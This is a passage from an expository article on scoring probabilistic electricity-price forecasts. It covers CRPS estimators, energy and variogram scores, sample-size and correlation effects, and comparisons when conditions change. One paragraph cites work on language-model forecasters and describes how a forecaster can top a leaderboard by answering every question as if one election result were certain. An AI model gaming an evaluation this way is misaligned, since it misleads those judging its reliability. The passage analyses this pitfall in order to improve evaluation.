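The plain estimator ranks the overconfident forecaster first when there are fewer than seven samples, and the true distribution first when there are seven or more. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the plain estimator can reward overconfidence in this way, and that the fair version is valid only if the samples are independent draws from a single distribution.

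The choice therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to judge. The fair estimator is right if the model could produce unlimited independent draws and the samples only stand in for its distribution. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses it because the average score then doesn't depend on the number of samples. If users receive only these samples, the plain estimator scores what they receive. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, uses the plain version because its simulations reuse a limited set of starting conditions and so are not independent. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) gives similar reasons and adds that the two versions differ little at around 50 samples.

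The "almost fair" version is a compromise between the plain and fair versions, with a setting α that runs from 0 (plain) to 1 (fair). With α = 0.95, the three samples above score €3.50. Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, write all three versions as one formula with different weights on the pairwise term.

Fair scores are right on average but noisy for a single case. With two samples, the fair score is zero whenever the price falls between them, however far apart they are.

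Computing every pairwise distance is slow for large samples. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, a paper on a widely used software package, give an equivalent formula that only requires sorting the samples. It also connects the two formats. Sorted samples act as quantiles at the levels (i − ½)/m, which for three samples are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The pinball losses of €40, €50 and €70 at these levels are 3.33, 5.00 and 1.67. Their average is 3.33, and doubling it gives the plain estimate of €6.67. (That the average matches the fair estimate is a coincidence.)

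### Log scores from samples

To compute a log score from samples, an evaluator must first estimate a density. The usual method is kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve on each sample and averages the curves. The evaluator must choose the width of the curves, called the bandwidth, and Jordan and colleagues warn that this choice can strongly affect the score when the outcome falls in the tail.

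For the three samples, the log score depends heavily on the bandwidth. If the price is €60, the log score is 4.9 with a bandwidth of €5 and 4.0 with a bandwidth of €10. If the price is €100, the scores are 21.6 and 8.8. The forecaster's samples are the same, so the difference of 12.8 comes entirely from the evaluator's choice of bandwidth. The plain CRPS estimate at €100 is €40 and involves no bandwidth.

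Some Bayesian models simulate many possible parameter values and then draw a price for each. If the price distribution has a known formula once the parameters are fixed, such as a normal distribution, averaging the exact densities at the actual price is better than smoothing the simulated prices. The forecaster must provide the parameter draws for the evaluator to do this.

### What hourly scores miss

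The standard practice for a day-ahead forecast is to average the 24 hourly CRPS values. This checks each hour's distribution but not how values at different hours vary together. Greenbury and colleagues note more generally that a CRPS averaged over components is proper for the components' separate distributions (the marginals) but not for their joint distribution.

Suppose two forecasters agree that the price at 18:00 is equally likely to be €40 or €60, and that the same is true at 19:00. The first believes the two prices move together, so the pair is either (40, 40) or (60, 60). The second believes they are independent, so each of the four combinations has a 25% probability. Their hourly distributions are identical, so their hourly CRPS values are too, whatever happens. But a generator selling one megawatt-hour in each hour would receive either €80 or €120 according to the first forecaster,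 while the second gives a 50% chance of €100.

Real prices are closer to the first case. Hirsch (2025), in *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, found that a standard model's errors in the German day-ahead auction were strongly correlated across hours, especially around noon. When a forecast is too low at noon, it is usually too low at 13:00 as well. But Hirsch knew of only two earlier day-ahead price studies that both modelled and evaluated this dependence. Most others scored only each hour's marginal distribution.

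### The energy score and the variogram score

The energy score extends the CRPS from a single price to a vector of prices:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Here y is the vector of 24 actual prices, X and X′ are independent draws of a whole day from the forecast, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. For a single hour, the score reduces to the CRPS. With simulated paths, the evaluator replaces the absolute differences in the sample formulas above with these distances. The fair correction also applies here, and *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) uses it. To save time, Hirsch and Ziel compare each path with only a few others instead of all of them.

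The variogram score, which Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed in 2015, looks at the differences between pairs of hours:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ )².

The weights wᵢⱼ set how much each pair of hours counts, and p is often 0.5. The score compares the gap between two hourly prices with the gap expected under the forecast.

The table scores the two forecasts above when both prices turn out to be €60. It also scores a third forecast, in which the hours move together but both prices are €30 too high. The variogram score uses p = 0.5 and counts the pair once.

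| Forecast | Average hourly CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | CRPS of the two-hour total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours move together | 5.00 | 7.07 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Hours independent | 5.00 | 8.54 | 5.00 | 12.50 |
| Hours move together, €30 too high | 15.00 | 21.21 | 0 | 30.00 |

If the prices move together, the first two rows also show the expected scores, because an outcome of (40, 40) gives the same values. The hourly CRPS is the same for the first two forecasts, and the variogram score is the same for the first and third. Adding the same amount to every hour leaves the differences between hours unchanged, so the variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. An evaluator who uses it also needs to score the hourly distributions.

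The energy score separates all three and is strictly proper, so only the true joint distribution minimizes its expected value. But it often changes little when a forecast gets the dependence wrong. *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies showing that the score responds more to a wrong mean than to a wrong variance or correlation, and that it distinguishes forecasts less well as the number of dimensions grows.

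In *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, Grothe, Kächele and Krüger (2022) built 90 evenly spaced quantiles of the power price for each hour of the day from a point forecast and its past errors. They combined the 24 sets of quantiles into 90 daily paths by copying the rank order of errors on past days, a method called the Schaake shuffle. If one past day had the lowest error at midnight and the second-lowest at 6:00, one path combines the lowest midnight price with the second-lowest 6:00 price. For comparison, they made a version that treats the hours as independent.

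On German prices from 2016 and 2017, the versions with and without the shuffle both had a CRPS of 3.297, because the shuffle doesn't change the hourly distributions. The energy score was 19.837 with the shuffle and 20.398 without it, a difference of under 3% but clearly statistically significant. Replacing the hourly distributions with normal ones raised the score from 19.837 to 21.138, more than twice the increase from removing the shuffle.

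The practical difference was much larger than 3%. Grothe and colleagues used the paths to forecast a typical commercial customer's daily power cost, which is a weighted sum of the 24 prices. Intervals meant to contain the cost 93.33% of the time contained it 93.27% of the time with the shuffle and 54.81% without it. When errors in neighbouring hours have the same sign, they add up over the day, but without the shuffle the simulated hours were independent, so the errors wrongly cancelled.

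The variogram score tends to be better at detecting wrong correlations, as *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) notes when adopting it. Pic and colleagues add that the score can discriminate better if the evaluator gives more weight to pairs expected to be closely related, which for power prices would be neighbouring hours.

### Building scores by transformation and aggregation

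A simpler way to check dependence is to score a quantity that depends on it, as the last column of the table above suggests. Pic and colleagues turn this idea into two general rules.

Under the transformation rule, if the evaluator applies the same function to the forecast and the outcome and then uses a proper score on the results, the new score is also proper. For example, a forecaster who issues the true distribution of the 24 prices also gives the true distribution of their total, so no other forecast has a lower expected score for the total. With simulated paths, the evaluator only needs to total the prices in each path and apply the sample CRPS to those totals.

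The function can be chosen to suit how the forecast will be used. The daily average suits a buyer who needs constant power all day. The highest price minus the lowest matters to a battery operator, who buys in cheap hours and sells in expensive ones. The number of hours with negative prices may matter to a solar farm. *WeatherNext 3* similarly scores weather maps on averages and maxima over neighbouring areas as well as at individual points.

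A transformed score, which is applied to a function of the 24 prices such as their total, is usually not strictly proper, because two different forecasts can imply the same distribution for the total. It is strictly proper only if the original score is strictly proper and the function is one-to-one, meaning that the 24 prices can be recovered from its result.

Under the aggregation rule, a sum of proper scores with non-negative weights is proper, and it is strictly proper if at least one component with a positive weight is. The averaged hourly CRPS is such a sum, and so is the variogram score, which adds up squared errors for transformed pairs of hours. An evaluator can also compute the energy score on blocks of hours, such as six blocks of four, and add the results. Blocks of one hour give the summed CRPS, and a single block of 24 gives the full energy score.

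*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* computes one variogram score over pairs of series at the same time and another over pairs of times in the same series. Having both makes it possible to tell whether an error is in the dependence between series or between times. For power prices, the first would check whether the forecast captures how German and French prices for 18:00 move together, and the second would do the same for German prices at 18:00 and 19:00.

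Pic and colleagues recommend several simple scores, each targeting a known feature, because a single strictly proper score ranks forecasts without showing why one did better. Results can differ between scores, as in Hirsch's study, where models of the joint distribution did well on the log score, the variogram score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score but had mixed results on other measures. In this setting, the Dawid–Sebastiani score uses the means and covariances of the 24 prices.

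| What the model delivers | Score | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for one hour's distribution | CRPS or log score | Exact formula where one exists |
| Evenly spaced quantiles | CRPS | Twice the average pinball loss |
| Independent samples standing in for a distribution | CRPS | Fair estimator |
| Fixed or dependent set of samples | CRPS | Plain estimator |
| Parameter draws from a Bayesian model | Log score | Average of the exact densities |
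| Simulated paths for the whole day | Hourly CRPS plus energy score | Sample estimators, with Euclidean distance for the energy score |
| The same paths, to check dependence | Variogram score, or CRPS of a daily total or spread | Apply the function to each path, then score |

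## Why one test case cannot rank two forecasters

Whichever score an evaluator chooses, its value for a single hour depends both on the forecast and on which price happened to occur. For a proper score, the split into entropy and divergence extends to a single case:

S(F, y) = H(G) + d(F, G) + luck,

where luck is S(F, y) − S(F, G), the gap between the realised score and its expected value. The entropy H(G) measures how hard the hour was to forecast. Only the divergence d(F, G) reflects the forecaster's quality. Luck averages zero over all the prices that could have occurred, but in any one hour it can be much larger than the divergence, and the evaluator sees only the total. Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's on the same hour removes the entropy and part of the luck.

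### A wrong forecaster who often wins

Let the outcome y follow the standard normal distribution N(0, 1). Forecaster A issues N(0, 1), which is the truth, and forecaster B issues N(0.2, 1). If zero stands for €80 and one unit for €10, B's mean is €2 too high and both forecasters state the correct standard deviation. Under the log score, the score difference, A minus B, is

y²/2 − (y − 0.2)²/2 = 0.2y − 0.02.

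A positive difference means B did better, so B beats A whenever y exceeds 0.1, that is, when the price is above €81, which happens in 46% of cases. The CRPS would give the same winner every time, because when two normal forecasts have the same spread, the one with its mean closer to the price gets the lower score.

Since y has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score difference has a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A's true advantage is therefore only a tenth of the typical variation due to chance.

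Averaging helps because luck partly cancels. The variances of independent score differences add, so the sum of n differences has a standard deviation of 0.2√n. A's expected lead in that sum is 0.02n, which grows faster. The average difference is the sum divided by n, so its expected value stays at −0.02 and its standard deviation, called the standard error, is 0.2/√n. This square-root law means that halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

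| Independent cases | Standard error of the average difference | Chance that B has the better average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 46% |
| 24 | 0.041 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 16% |
| 400 | 0.010 | 2.3% |

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, finds the same odds for yes-or-no events under the Brier score. For events with a true probability of 0.5, a forecaster who states 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, and one who states 0.6 scores either 0.16 or 0.36, for an average of 0.26. The error raises the average score by 0.01, but each score is 0.1 above or below that average, so the ratio is again one to ten. The second forecaster gets a better average score than the first 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400.

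### How many cases a comparison needs

The ratio of the mean score difference to its standard deviation determines the number of cases. Suppose the evaluator uses a one-sided 5% test, which declares A better only if the average difference lies more than 1.645 standard errors below zero. If A and B were equally good, this would happen 5% of the time. The power of the test is the chance that it detects a real advantage. For 80% power, the expected difference must lie a further 0.842 standard errors out, or 2.49 in all. With m for the size of the mean difference and s for its standard deviation, this requires m√n/s = 2.49, so

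n = (2.49 × s/m)².

For A and B, s/m is 10 and n is about 620. A needs only about 270 cases to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

Small errors are much harder to detect than large ones. If B's mean is wrong by d units, the score difference has mean d²/2 and standard deviation d. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is d/2, so halving the error quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it.

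| B's mean is too high by | Chance that B wins a single case | Independent cases for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 48% | 2,470 |
| €2 | 46% | 620 |
| €5 | 40% | 99 |
| €10 | 31% | 25 |

Even a forecaster who is off by a full standard deviation wins almost a third of single cases.

US presidential elections are so infrequent that ranking two forecasters by their results can take decades or even millennia. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, imagined a series of elections in which one candidate always has an 89% chance of winning and a forecaster always states that exact chance. This forecaster needs seven elections, or 28 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who always says 50%. Against a rival who always says 85%, the forecaster needs 2,588 years.

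The evaluator needs far fewer cases when scoring both forecasters on the same hours. A's log score has a standard deviation of 0.71 and B's has 0.73, but the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of only 0.2. An unusual price raises both scores, so most of this shared luck cancels in the difference. Scoring A on one set of hours and B on another would take about 16,000 hours for each forecaster to reach the same statistical power.

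Even a score averaged over a thousand cases can rank forecasters in the wrong order. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen drew outcomes from a Gumbel distribution, which has a long right tail, and compared the true distribution with four others fitted to past data. Over 1,000 cases, the CRPS ranked the true distribution third, behind a fitted Gumbel distribution and a fitted t-distribution, while the log score ranked it first. Over a million cases, both scores gave the same order. The fitted Gumbel was close to the true distribution, so confusing the two would matter little to a user, but the t-distribution had the wrong shape.

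*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) uses power analysis to find out how many outcomes are needed to distinguish a wrong forecast from the true one with a given score. It adds that small samples can make the scores noisier and reduce the power.

Winning is weaker evidence of accuracy when many forecasters compete. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 yes-or-no questions. In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant whose typical error was five percentage points smaller than the opponent's won between 73% and 78% of the time. But when 300 contestants with typical errors from 0 to 30 points competed, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. The most accurate contestants stated nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same score.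 The less accurate contestants' scores varied more, because a few of them happened to err toward the actual outcome on most questions.

The paradox weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Aldous also points out that the simulation treats contestants' errors as independent, whereas real forecasters see the same evidence and tend to err together. Still, a power company that tests dozens of price models over a short period and buys the winner faces the same problem.

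MacKay describes a forecasting tournament that the mathematics department at York ran on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay won with an average Brier score 0.002 better than that of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is above 0.02, so MacKay had probably been lucky.

### Twenty-four hours are not twenty-four cases

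The figures for A and B assume independent cases, but the hours of a day share the same weather, demand and power station outages. If the wind is weaker than forecast one afternoon, prices are higher than expected for many hours in a row, and B, whose mean is too high, may score better than A in all of them. *Wind Energy* (2013) notes that forecast errors are necessarily correlated when forecasts look more than one step ahead, as day-ahead price forecasts do.

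What matters is the correlation between score differences, not between prices. Let r be the correlation between the differences in neighbouring hours, and suppose it falls to r² two hours apart, r³ three hours apart and so on. For a long series of N hours, the variance of the average difference is about

(s²/N) × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (s²/N) × (1 + r)/(1 − r).

Independent cases would give s²/N. The series therefore carries as much information as a smaller number of independent cases, called the effective number of cases or effective sample size:

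N_eff = N(1 − r)/(1 + r).

If the score differences in consecutive hours have a correlation of r = 0.9, 19 hours count as one independent case, and the 8,760 hours of a year are worth about 460. After a year, B, the worse forecaster, still has a 1.6% chance of the better average, whereas with 8,760 independent cases the chance would be practically zero. A one-sided 5% test on a year of hourly prices has only a 69% chance of detecting that A is better. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 490 days of prices.

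If we use the exact sum for 24 hours instead of the long-series formula, a single day is equivalent to about two independent cases. B's chance of winning the day is therefore 44%, rather than the 31% in the table for 24 independent cases.

Weather researchers make this correction routinely. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) applies the same formula to score differences between weather models, using the correlation between successive forecast start dates. *GraphCast* (2022) compares the errors of an AI weather model with those of a leading conventional model on 730 forecasts, two a day throughout 2018. After a correction for correlation, the 730 forecasts were equivalent to between 16 and 501 independent ones, depending on the weather variable, the altitude and how far ahead the forecast looked.

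The formula is accurate only if the correlation fades as fast as assumed. With r = 0.9, the assumed correlation falls to 0.08 after 24 hours. If one forecaster has an advantage that lasts throughout a cold spell, score differences several days apart will still be correlated, and 460 is too high.

A different assumption shows why finer data don't help much. Suppose every pair of prices on the same day has score differences with correlation ρ, and different days are independent. With N prices a day over T days, the variance of the average is

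s²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + s²ρ/T.

Grimmer and colleagues give this formula for the share of states that a forecaster calls correctly. Increasing the number of cases, N, reduces only the first term. If the correlation between cases, ρ, is 0.5, a day of 24 hourly prices is worth 1.92 independent cases and a day of 96 quarter-hourly prices is worth 1.98. At that correlation, a day can't be worth more than two independent cases however finely the auction divides it, so the evaluator needs more days.

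Fifty state results from one election do not count as fifty separate tests of a forecast. Grimmer and colleagues simulated future elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treating that model as the truth. Even with scores for every state, it took between 14 and 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, to tell the model apart from four rival forecasts.

A forecaster can also exploit this dependence. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a forecaster who must answer a set of questions in 2023 about US politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the 2024 presidential election, so the result depends mostly on that one event, however many questions there are. A forecaster who picks one candidate and answers everything as if that candidate had won has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and is much more likely to top the ranking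 than a calibrated forecaster.

### The same hour never comes back

An evaluator can't repeat 18:00 on 14 January many times to average out luck, and if the process is nonstationary, later hours may have different distributions. The evaluator therefore can't observe how often forecaster B would have scored better in that hour.

Statisticians often define what a comparison should estimate by imagining that it is repeated many times. The significance tests in *GenCast* concern the scores that the models would reach with "infinite years of evaluation data", assuming that the climate is stationary. Imagining such repetition is less plausible for one-off events. Crane and Martin (2017), in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, call the idea of repeating an election many times "a fantasy".

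If B beats A at 18:00 on 14 January, B may be the better forecaster in general, may be better only in conditions like those of that evening, or may have been wrong and lucky. It is hard to tell from one price which explanation is right. Suppose that the true distribution is A's forecast, N(0, 1), in half of all hours and B's forecast, N(0.2, 1), in the other half. B wins 46% of the hours in which A is right and 54% of the hours in which B is right. Before the price is known, there is a 50% chance that B is right for that hour, and a win for B raises that chance only to 54%.

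Using the price itself, instead of just the winner, adds little information. A price of €85 raises the chance that B is right to 52%, and a price of €100, two standard deviations above A's mean, raises it to 59%. Even an evaluator who knew that B was right for that hour would not know which forecaster is better for the next.

Scores from different hours can still be averaged, even if every event has its own unseen probability. In *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) show that the average realised score difference approaches the average expected difference for the same events, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of events. The next section covers what this average measures when conditions change.

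### What a single outcome can refute

One outcome can prove a forecast wrong if the forecast gave it zero probability. If a price model rules out negative prices and the price turns out to be −€5, the model's distribution for that hour was wrong. The average log score then becomes infinite and stays infinite, however good the later scores are. The York tournament switched to the log score after 2014, and some players who put all their probability on one result towards the end finished with an infinite penalty. The Brier score and the CRPS stay finite, so an evaluator who looks only at their averages could miss that the forecast was proved wrong.

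Forecasts made of samples need more care. If a perfect model supplies 50 independent simulated prices, the actual price still falls outside their range in 2 cases out of 51, or about 4% of the time. Such a miss can result from the small sample alone, so it doesn't refute the model.

Small probabilities above zero allow a weaker conclusion, according to a rule known as Cournot's principle. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) states the rule for an event that someone names in advance and that then happens. If the forecast gave the event probability α, the evidence against the forecast is 1/α. A one-euro bet on the event at the forecast's odds would pay 1/α euros. The evidence is 1,000 for an event with a probability of 0.1% and 10 for an event with a probability of 10%.

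A critic must name the event in advance because something improbable always happens. Under the forecast N(80, 10²), the most likely price to the cent is €80.00, and even that has a probability of only about 1 in 2,500. A critic who saw the price first and then named that exact value as the event could discredit any forecast. Searching through many hours for an improbable event causes the same problem. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives one event a 1% probability each hour, about 88 of those events should happen in a year. Shafer therefore requires anyone who makes several such bets against a forecaster to report the combined result, not just the wins.

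*The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), a history of the foundations of probability, distinguishes two forms of Cournot's principle. The strong form holds that an event with a very small probability, chosen in advance, will not happen on a single trial, so one outcome can count against a forecast. The weak form holds only that such events happen rarely over many trials.

The 2016 US presidential election shows the limits of judging forecasts by a single outcome. Crane and Martin report that four well-known forecasts on the morning of the vote gave Hillary Clinton chances of winning of 72%, 91%, 98% and 99%, and Donald Trump won. The comparison below leaves out the minor candidates.

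| Forecaster | Stated chance of a Trump win | Evidence against the forecast (1/α) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 28% | 3.6 | 1.27 |
| *The New York Times* | 9% | 11 | 2.41 |
| *The Huffington Post* | 2% | 50 | 3.91 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 1% | 100 | 4.61 |

The result counts heavily against the last two forecasts and hardly at all against the first. Crane and Martin divide the forecasts similarly, treating a forecast as ruling out a candidate only if it gives that candidate less than a 5% chance. By that rule, the last two forecasts wrongly predicted a Clinton win, while the first two left both candidates possible. Choosing between 28% and 9% is harder. Trump's win favours 28% by about 3 to 1, but a Clinton win would have favoured 9% by about 1.3 to 1, and nobody will learn what the true chance was.

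Suppose a forecaster states a 10% chance of a negative price, and the price then falls below zero. That is no reason to call the forecast wrong, because an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But if the forecaster states 10% for 100 independent hours and the price is negative in 30 of them, that is good evidence that the forecasts were too low. If they were right, the expected number would be 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so 30 is more than six standard deviations too many.

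One outcome can prove a forecaster wrong without showing that it is worse than another. Suppose one price model is exact except that it gives no chance to prices above €1,000, when their true chance is one in a million. Another allows every price, but its forecasts are €20 too high all year. A single price of €1,200 refutes the first model, yet almost every bidder would do better to use it than the second. The section on rare outcomes covers proper scores that give more weight to extreme prices, which let an evaluator judge forecasts of those prices without relying on one spike.

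## What an average score measures when conditions change

The usual way to reduce the effect of luck is to average the score difference over many cases. If electricity prices were stationary, this average would approach a fixed number, A's long-run expected score minus B's. But they are not stationary, and every hour has its own true distribution, so there may be no fixed number to approach. The average still estimates how the two forecasters compared under the conditions of the test period.

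### The average conditional score difference

Because the auction publishes 24 prices together, it is simplest to work with days. Let Dₜ be the score difference, A minus B, averaged over the 24 hours of day t. Let eₜ be the expected value of Dₜ given everything known at the forecast origin, such as earlier prices, weather forecasts and fuel prices. Nobody can compute eₜ, since it depends on the true distribution, and it can change every day. The target is its mean over the T days of the test period, the average conditional score difference:

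Δ = (1/T) Σ eₜ.

In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2023) use this target to compare two forecasters who predict a sequence of events, and they let it change as each new event is added to the average. The evaluator estimates it with the realised average, (1/T) Σ Dₜ.

The target, the mean expected score difference over the test period, makes sense even without stationarity. Suppose A always gives a 20% chance of a negative price at 14:00 and B always gives 30%. Over 100 days, the true chance is 10% on 50 calm days and 50% on 50 windy ones. If the true chance is p, A's expected Brier score minus B's is (0.2 − p)² − (0.3 − p)², or 0.2p − 0.05. This is −0.03 on calm days, when A is closer to the true chance, and +0.05 on windy days, when B is closer. The mean over the 100 days is +0.01, in B's favour.

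The realised average difference is 0.2 times the share of days with a negative price, minus 0.05. The expected number of such days is 30. If there are 33, the average difference is 0.016. A would have the better average score if there were fewer than 25, which has a probability of about 9%.

### Why the luck cancels without stationarity

Lai and colleagues proved that the realised average approaches the target even if the true probabilities keep changing. Let uₜ = Dₜ − eₜ be the luck in day t's score difference. The argument has four steps:

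1. At the forecast origin for day t, the expected value of uₜ is zero. This follows from the definition of eₜ, whatever the true distribution is that day.
2. By then, the prices of all earlier days are public, so the luck of any earlier day s is a known number. The expected value of uₛ × uₜ is that number times zero. Luck on one day is therefore uncorrelated with luck on any other.
3. The variances of uncorrelated quantities add. If no day's luck has a variance above v, the variance of the sum over T days is at most Tv, and the variance of the average is at most v/T.
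4. The standard error of the realised average around the target is therefore at most √(v/T), which shrinks towards zero as the test period grows.

None of the steps requires the days to be alike. The running total of the uₜ is a martingale, which means it behaves like the winnings of a gambler who makes one fair bet a day and may change the game and the stake each time.

Lai and colleagues work this out for yes-or-no events and then extend it to other outcomes. They show that the gap between the realised average and the target goes to zero with probability one if the average variance stays bounded. If that variance also converges to a positive value, the gap is approximately normal for long test periods, which gives a confidence interval. For comparing average scores without stationarity, Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 2023 preprint in their review, *Modeling and scoring dynamic probabilistic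 forecasts* by Thibault Modeste, Clément Dombry and Anne-Laure Fougères.

Calculating the confidence interval requires the variance of the luck, which depends on the unknown true probabilities. A yes-or-no event with true probability p has variance p(1 − p), which Lai and colleagues replace with its largest possible value, 1/4. In the example above, the true standard error over 100 days is 0.0082, and the cautious estimate is 0.0100.

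Because the entropy cancels, the target of 0.01 is also the difference between the forecasters' average squared distances from the true probability, 0.05 for A and 0.04 for B. An evaluator can therefore estimate this difference without knowing the true probability on any day. Estimating each distance separately requires a further assumption, for example that some groups of cases share the same true probability.

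### What the argument requires

Step 3 needs a limit on the variance, which the CRPS provides if the two forecasts are not too far apart. For the narrow forecast N(50, 5²) and the wide forecast N(50, 10²), the difference in CRPS always lies between −€1.17 and €2.82, so its standard deviation can't exceed €2.00. If two forecasters differed like this in every hour of a year, the standard error of their average difference over 365 days would be at most about €0.10. The log score has no such limit for normal forecasts with different spreads, so its average might never converge if price spikes are extreme enough.

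Step 2 needs yesterday's outcomes to be public when the forecaster issues today's distributions. In the day-ahead auction, this holds from one day to the next but not from one hour to the next within a day, so the argument starts from daily averages. For forecasts issued three days ahead, the luck of neighbouring days overlaps, so the average still converges, but more slowly.

Step 1 restricts how the evaluator picks cases. Dawid called a test set admissible if the decision to include each case uses only information available before its outcome. An evaluator can therefore choose to score only the days with a low wind forecast. But an evaluator who scores only the hours in which the price turned out to be above €200 has picked cases partly by their luck, so the luck no longer averages zero.

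Luck is uncorrelated between days, but score differences can be correlated, for instance when forecaster B scores better throughout a cold spell. This correlation doesn't add uncertainty about which forecaster was better during the test period, because the cold spell was part of that period. It matters a great deal for judging which would be better over many years, since one winter may contain only one or two cold spells.

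### One crisis can decide a year

Suppose A's average CRPS is €1 per megawatt-hour lower than B's on 329 days of a year and €12 higher during a 36-day crisis, such as a gas shortage. Suppose also that the realised differences equal the expected ones, so luck plays no part. The daily differences add up to −329 + 432 = 103 over the year, so B's average score is lower by 103/365, or about €0.28 per megawatt-hour.

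If a test lasts only 28 days and k of them fall in the crisis, the differences add up to 13k − 28, so A comes first when k is 2 or less.

| Test period | Crisis days | Average difference, A minus B | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 36 | +0.28 | B |
| 28 days, outside the crisis | 0 | −1.00 | A |
| 28 days, touching the crisis | 2 | −0.07 | A |
| 28 days, touching the crisis | 3 | +0.39 | B |
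| 28 days, inside the crisis | 28 | +12.00 | B |

We can treat the year as a circle, so that a test that starts in late December continues in January. Of the 365 possible starting days, 59 give a test with at least three crisis days. A ranks first in the other 306, or 84%. With a 90-day test, A still ranks first for 252 starting days, or 69%.

Each short test is accurate for its own 28 days, and luck plays no part in the results. The tests that rank A first do so because their mix of conditions differs from the year's, and no statistical correction within those 28 days could reveal that difference.

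The full year has the same limitation as a basis for choosing next year's forecaster. If q is the share of crisis days, the average difference is 13q − 1, so A is better whenever q is below 1/13, or about 28 days a year. With 20 crisis days next year, A would be ahead by €0.29, almost exactly B's lead this year. If a 36-day crisis comes only every second year, A is ahead by €0.36 in the long run. The test year has 8,760 scored hours but only one crisis, so it provides very little evidence of how often crises occur.

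A more useful report gives the two averages separately, −1 for normal days and +12 for crisis days. Buyers can then weight them by the number of crisis days they expect. The definition of a crisis has to use information available before the auction, such as a gas price above some level, or the selection problem returns.

### Average merit and the next case

Being better on average is a much weaker claim than being better every time. In Choe and Ramdas's strong hypothesis, one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every step. Evidence against it shows only that the other was better at some point, which is seldom surprising. In the crisis example, a single crisis day refutes the claim that A is always at least as good as B. Choe and Ramdas think the strong hypothesis is plausible mainly when one person produces both forecasts, using more information or a better model for one of them.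 For unrelated forecasters, they test the average.

Their baseball data include the chances that the website FiveThirtyEight and the Las Vegas betting odds gave the Washington Nationals in each of the seven games of the 2019 World Series. FiveThirtyEight had the better Brier score in four games, but Vegas had the better average, 0.295 against 0.302. A forecast of 50% for every game would have averaged 0.250. An imaginary Nationals fan who never put the team's chances below 60% would have averaged 0.274, which is also better than FiveThirtyEight and Vegas. Over 25,165 major-league games from 2010 to 2019, Vegas was better than FiveThirtyEight on average, and from about the 10,000th game onwards the 95% bounds on the average expected difference favored Vegas.

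Past averages are also an imperfect guide to later rankings. In *A Verifier from the Past*, Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) gave Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, different versions of the same history. One version contained only the most recent part of the series, and another contained the changes between values instead of the values. To choose among the versions, they ran a backtest, forecasting from earlier dates for which the outcomes were already known and ranking the versions by their errors. They then compared this ranking with the one on later data. They were ranking inputs to one model rather than competing models, but both cases use past scores to predict future performance.

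| How they compared the rankings | Median rank correlation | Backtest's first choice was the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Over all forecast windows of a configuration | 0.63 | 19% |
| For each forecast window separately | 0.25 | about 11% |

A configuration here is a set of forecasting tasks that share a benchmark dataset and horizon, and a forecast window is one of those tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

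Luck in single windows would produce some of the drop from 0.63 to 0.25. Conditions also seem to change. Backtests that ran up to the present reduced the error of the point forecasts by 1.60%, while those that stopped four forecast horizons earlier reduced it by 0.41%.

Choosing the best version for each window after seeing the outcome would have reduced the CRPS by 17% to 19%, depending on the model. The best fixed choice for each configuration would have reduced it by 1.4% to 4.1%, and the method achieved a reduction of 0.4% to 1.3%. A forecaster could not expect to achieve the full 17% to 19%, because choosing versions after the outcome also selects some that did well by luck. Choudhry and colleagues likewise treat this figure as a diagnostic, not a goal.

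Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, looked at one reason rankings change. For each forecast window, they estimated how much of the future a linear rule could explain from the history. This share rose and fell over time within a single series, which they call predictability drift. When it dropped, the squared errors of both models they tracked rose sharply. These were errors of point forecasts, not scores of distributions.

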